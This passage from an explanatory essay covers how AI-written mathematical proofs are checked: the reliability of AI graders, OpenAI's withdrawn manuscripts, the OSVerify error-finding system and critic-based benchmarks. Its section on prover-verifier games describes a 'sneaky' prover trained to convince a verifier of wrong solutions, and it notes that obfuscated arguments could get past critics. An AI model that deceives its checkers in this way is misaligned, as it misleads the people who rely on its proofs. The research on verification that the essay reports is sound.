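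The experts gave 1 to a complete proof, 0.9 to one with only minor flaws in exposition, and 0.25 to one with a fundamental logical error. A score of 0.75 often meant a well-organised proof with a few subtle but fatal gaps. A proof needed at least 0.9 to pass, and 67.7% passed. Seven AI models then graded the same proofs.

The published rates imply the following results for every 1,000 proofs, of which the experts would pass 677 and fail 323.

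| AI grader | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs among them | Sound proofs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 722 | 128 | 83 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 741 | 123 | 59 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 902 | 242 | 17 |

DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate was closest to the experts', but partly because the flawed proofs it passed offset the correct proofs it rejected. GPT-5.2 Pro was the strongest grader overall, but it still passed 38% of the flawed proofs. About one in six of the proofs it passed were flawed, compared with one in three of all the proofs.

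The graders' standards also varied by subject. In combinatorics, several were much more generous than the experts. In complex analysis, some were harsher, because experts accept familiar steps that a proof doesn't spell out. More detailed marking instructions barely changed how closely GPT-5.2 Pro agreed with the experts. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max gave slightly higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting.

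All these graders date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger models. The results are therefore better evidence about the kinds of mistakes AI graders make than about how often the best current graders err.

### First Proof

Course problems have known solutions, so graders can compare a new proof with an old one. In the First Proof exercise of February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas from their current research for AI systems to prove. Liu reports that experts judged an internal OpenAI model's proofs of about five lemmas correct. A majority of assessors accepted six proofs from Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent.

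Deciding by majority allows for disagreement among specialists. The organisers also chose lemmas they had already proved, so people who knew a correct proof could help judge the answers. When an AI model claims to have solved an open problem, nobody already knows a correct proof.

### The October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted claimed complete solutions for 63% of the problems and solved special cases for another 27%. Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the problems, but when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

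The first serious error, a sign error, was found within a day. It invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on, and OpenAI withdrew all three, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen more, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). The revisions repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and replaced an outdated citation.

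Only three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) were withdrawn, but that reflects only the errors people found in the first few days. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. A specialist who took a week to check each manuscript would need about 14 years to check all 722. The mathematician Henry Cohn has warned that publishing AI-generated solutions without verifying them can shift a great deal of work onto other researchers.

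### Searching for an error and confirming one

*OSVerify*, a system developed at Stanford, aims to reduce this work by separating two tasks. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, reasoned that finding an error means searching a whole proof, while confirming one means looking at a single place. OSVerify works as follows:

1. An AI model splits the proof into two parts and usually splits each of those again. It searches the whole proof and every part for possible errors.
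2. Another copy of the model considers one alleged error at a time. It decides whether the error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof, and repeats this judgement 16 times.
3. OSVerify rejects the proof if the model calls any one of the errors serious often enough.

People also find it easier to judge a possible error once it has been pointed out. Alcock and Weber's students did much better once someone pointed them to the last line. In one of Nie and colleagues' tests, a model that judged whole research proofs rated a bad proof as more suspect than a good one 68% of the time. When it judged alleged errors instead, it ranked serious ones above the others 90% of the time.

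Nie and colleagues used fairly weak models to imitate problems too hard for the checker to solve. They wanted to reject as many bad proofs as possible while rejecting at most 5% of the good ones. On AI answers to First Proof problems, asking the model for 16 verdicts on each whole proof caught 35.9% of the bad proofs. OSVerify caught 58.0%, and 62.3% after the researchers trained the model that judges alleged errors.

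Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs and only ten are valid. Repeated verdicts would leave an expert with 635 bad proofs to read, OSVerify would leave 416, and the trained version would leave 373. Even with the trained version, the expert would read about 40 bad proofs for every good one. The real results could be worse, because Nie and colleagues chose the rejection threshold using the same proofs they tested on. The test also included only 35 valid proofs, so the 5% limit allowed the system to wrongly reject only one.

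With stronger models, OSVerify has also found errors in new research. Nie and colleagues gave it eleven OpenAI preprints, and it found nontrivial mistakes in all of them. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal models had missed. OSVerify also found an error in a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years, after twelve rounds of review by other AI systems had found none.

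Liu, who helped develop OSVerify, describes a harder case. An AI model had drafted a proof of a conjecture from 2022, and OSVerify found a major error. The model repaired the proof, and three further AI reviews found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. These examples show that a clean report from several AI reviewers is weak evidence that a proof is correct, particularly if the reviewers tend to miss the same things. We can't tell from them how often OSVerify itself misses errors, because its developers chose the examples and nobody knows which errors remain undiscovered.

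### Which errors change the result?

All eleven preprints contained real mistakes, but their main conclusions survived revision. If someone reports that a proof contains an error, the result may therefore still be true and the proof easy to repair. The errors found in 2026 had quite different consequences:

- The sign error left three papers without a valid proof. Their theorems may still be true.
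- Some of the fourteen revised manuscripts stated a result incorrectly. Anyone who had relied on the original wording might have used a false theorem, even if the main idea was right.
- Other revisions repaired a proof without changing its conclusion. The error in the Manin constant proof was of this kind. It affected three places, and OSVerify suggested a fix for each.
- An outdated citation or an unclear assumption makes a proof harder to check but may leave the mathematics untouched.

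Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can ignore most errors of the last two kinds, but someone who wants to reuse a lemma can't, because the mistake may be in the part they need.

The eleven preprints are also too few to show that errors in AI proofs rarely matter. Even if 24% of such papers had a main result that couldn't be saved, a random sample of eleven would include none of them about one time in twenty. The eleven weren't a random sample either, since each claimed to solve a central problem in its field.

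Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, propose judging AI mathematics entirely by examining specific alleged errors. One model answers a question, and another tries to show that the answer is wrong, for example by giving a counterexample to a lemma. A panel of models votes on the objection. If the vote isn't unanimous, people decide. An answer counts as correct if no objection succeeds. In tests with eight models, the models' rankings stayed much the same when weaker models replaced the human judges.

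This saves people from reading a 50-page proof, but "correct" then means only that these critics found no error they could demonstrate. An obfuscated argument, whose flaw no honest critic can locate, could pass. Marro and colleagues partly guard against this by letting a critic object that an answer leaves out steps a judge would need. The answer fails if the judges agree.

### Training models to write checkable proofs

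A rule like that favors clear writing. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train for clarity directly in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They used school-level word problems with known answers. A strong model, the *prover*, wrote solutions, and a much smaller model, the *verifier*, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

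The prover earned a reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" rounds and incorrect solutions in its "sneaky" rounds. The verifier then trained on the new solutions, and the cycle repeated. Over time, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover's solutions became easier to check.

The training involved no human judges, but as it went on, people given little time became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky ones. The same method therefore also produces a model that is better at deceiving people.

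Kirchner and colleagues also trained a model only to get correct answers. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes judging its highly optimised solutions as judging less optimised ones. But that model solved more problems than the one trained to be checkable, and the researchers called the checkable model's lower accuracy a *legibility tax*. The solutions were a few lines of school arithmetic, so they may be a poor guide to the size of the tax for a research paper.

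Dividing the work between two models might avoid the tax. One would learn only to solve problems, and the other would learn to rewrite the solutions in a checkable form without changing the answers. Mathematicians have long done something similar when they replace a clumsy first proof with a better one.

A proof assistant can confirm that a rewritten formal proof is still valid, which makes training much easier. In 2025 Alex Gu and colleagues used Lean this way to train *ProofOptimizer*, a model that shortens Lean proofs. It shortened machine-written proofs by 87% on one set of mostly school-level problems and by 57% on problems from the Putnam, an American university competition. It also shortened another system's proofs of problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad by 49%.

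A shorter proof takes less time to read but isn't always clearer. One powerful Lean command can replace ten lines that a person could have followed. Clarity is harder to score than length, so a model trained to shorten proofs may remove the explanation along with the repetition.

For prose proofs, people still do much of the rewriting. Liu reports that Alec Shelley and Henry Bosch asked Pharos, the team of AI agents described earlier, to put two geometric problems into a common framework. It produced a manuscript in an hour or less and then improved some of the bounds. Shelley and Bosch spent several days simplifying and clarifying the proof with another AI model before publishing it. In this case, making the proof readable probably took longer than finding the framework.

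Developers could do more of this work. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises better exposition and citations in future releases. Researchers could hold companies to such promises by comparing how long specialists take to find errors planted in their old and new papers.

### Will people lose the ability to check proofs?

Even a very clear proof needs a reader who can judge it. If AI models do most of the proving, people may stop learning how to prove theorems and eventually be unable to check proofs. Osano argues that students can't spot an error in a derivation if they have never learned its correct form, and can't properly criticise a proof they couldn't have constructed.

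People often reply that calculators raised the same fear. Students did get worse at mental arithmetic, but their understanding of numbers didn't collapse. Osano thinks this was because students learned basic arithmetic first, and because calculators could only calculate, so students still had to set up problems and write proofs themselves. AI models can attempt all of these tasks. They can also give a wrong explanation as fluently as a right one, and a beginner may not notice the difference.

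Osano therefore recommends that students construct proofs themselves before they delegate the work, and that they delegate only what they can check independently. Osano supports this recommendation with an argument rather than measurements, and leaves open whether checking proofs depends on having learned to write them, or only appears to because universities have always taught the two together.

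The studies of proof reading don't settle this. Research mathematicians look for missing reasons more actively than undergraduates, but they have also read many more proofs. Either kind of practice could explain the difference.

Some related evidence comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish doctors who had begun using AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes could have contributed to the fall, and the study doesn't show whether people forget how to check a task when they stop performing it. But it gives some reason to doubt that experts will keep a skill they rarely use without AI.

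The evidence from AI models is mixed. Gonzalez and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI judges failed on problems they couldn't solve themselves. But Nie and colleagues improved OSVerify by training a model only to judge alleged errors. On Putnam problems, the share of bad proofs it caught rose from 70.4% to 89.6%. So a model can get better at checking proofs without extra training in writing them, although this one could already prove some things.

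People may be able to do the same. Alcock and Weber's students needed only one question to start rejecting a bad argument, which suggests that part of judging a proof is a habit of asking whether each line follows. That habit is probably much easier to teach than the ability to find new proofs. It wouldn't be enough for a research paper, where a reader has to know the subject to tell which unstated steps are standard and which are false.

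A university could test the objection directly by teaching one group of students to write proofs and another only to find errors in them, for the same number of hours. Both groups would then look for planted errors in unfamiliar proofs, with and without AI help. If the students taught only to find errors did as well as the others, people could stop proving most theorems and still learn to check proofs. If they did much worse, some people would have to keep proving theorems that machines can already prove, as training for checking.
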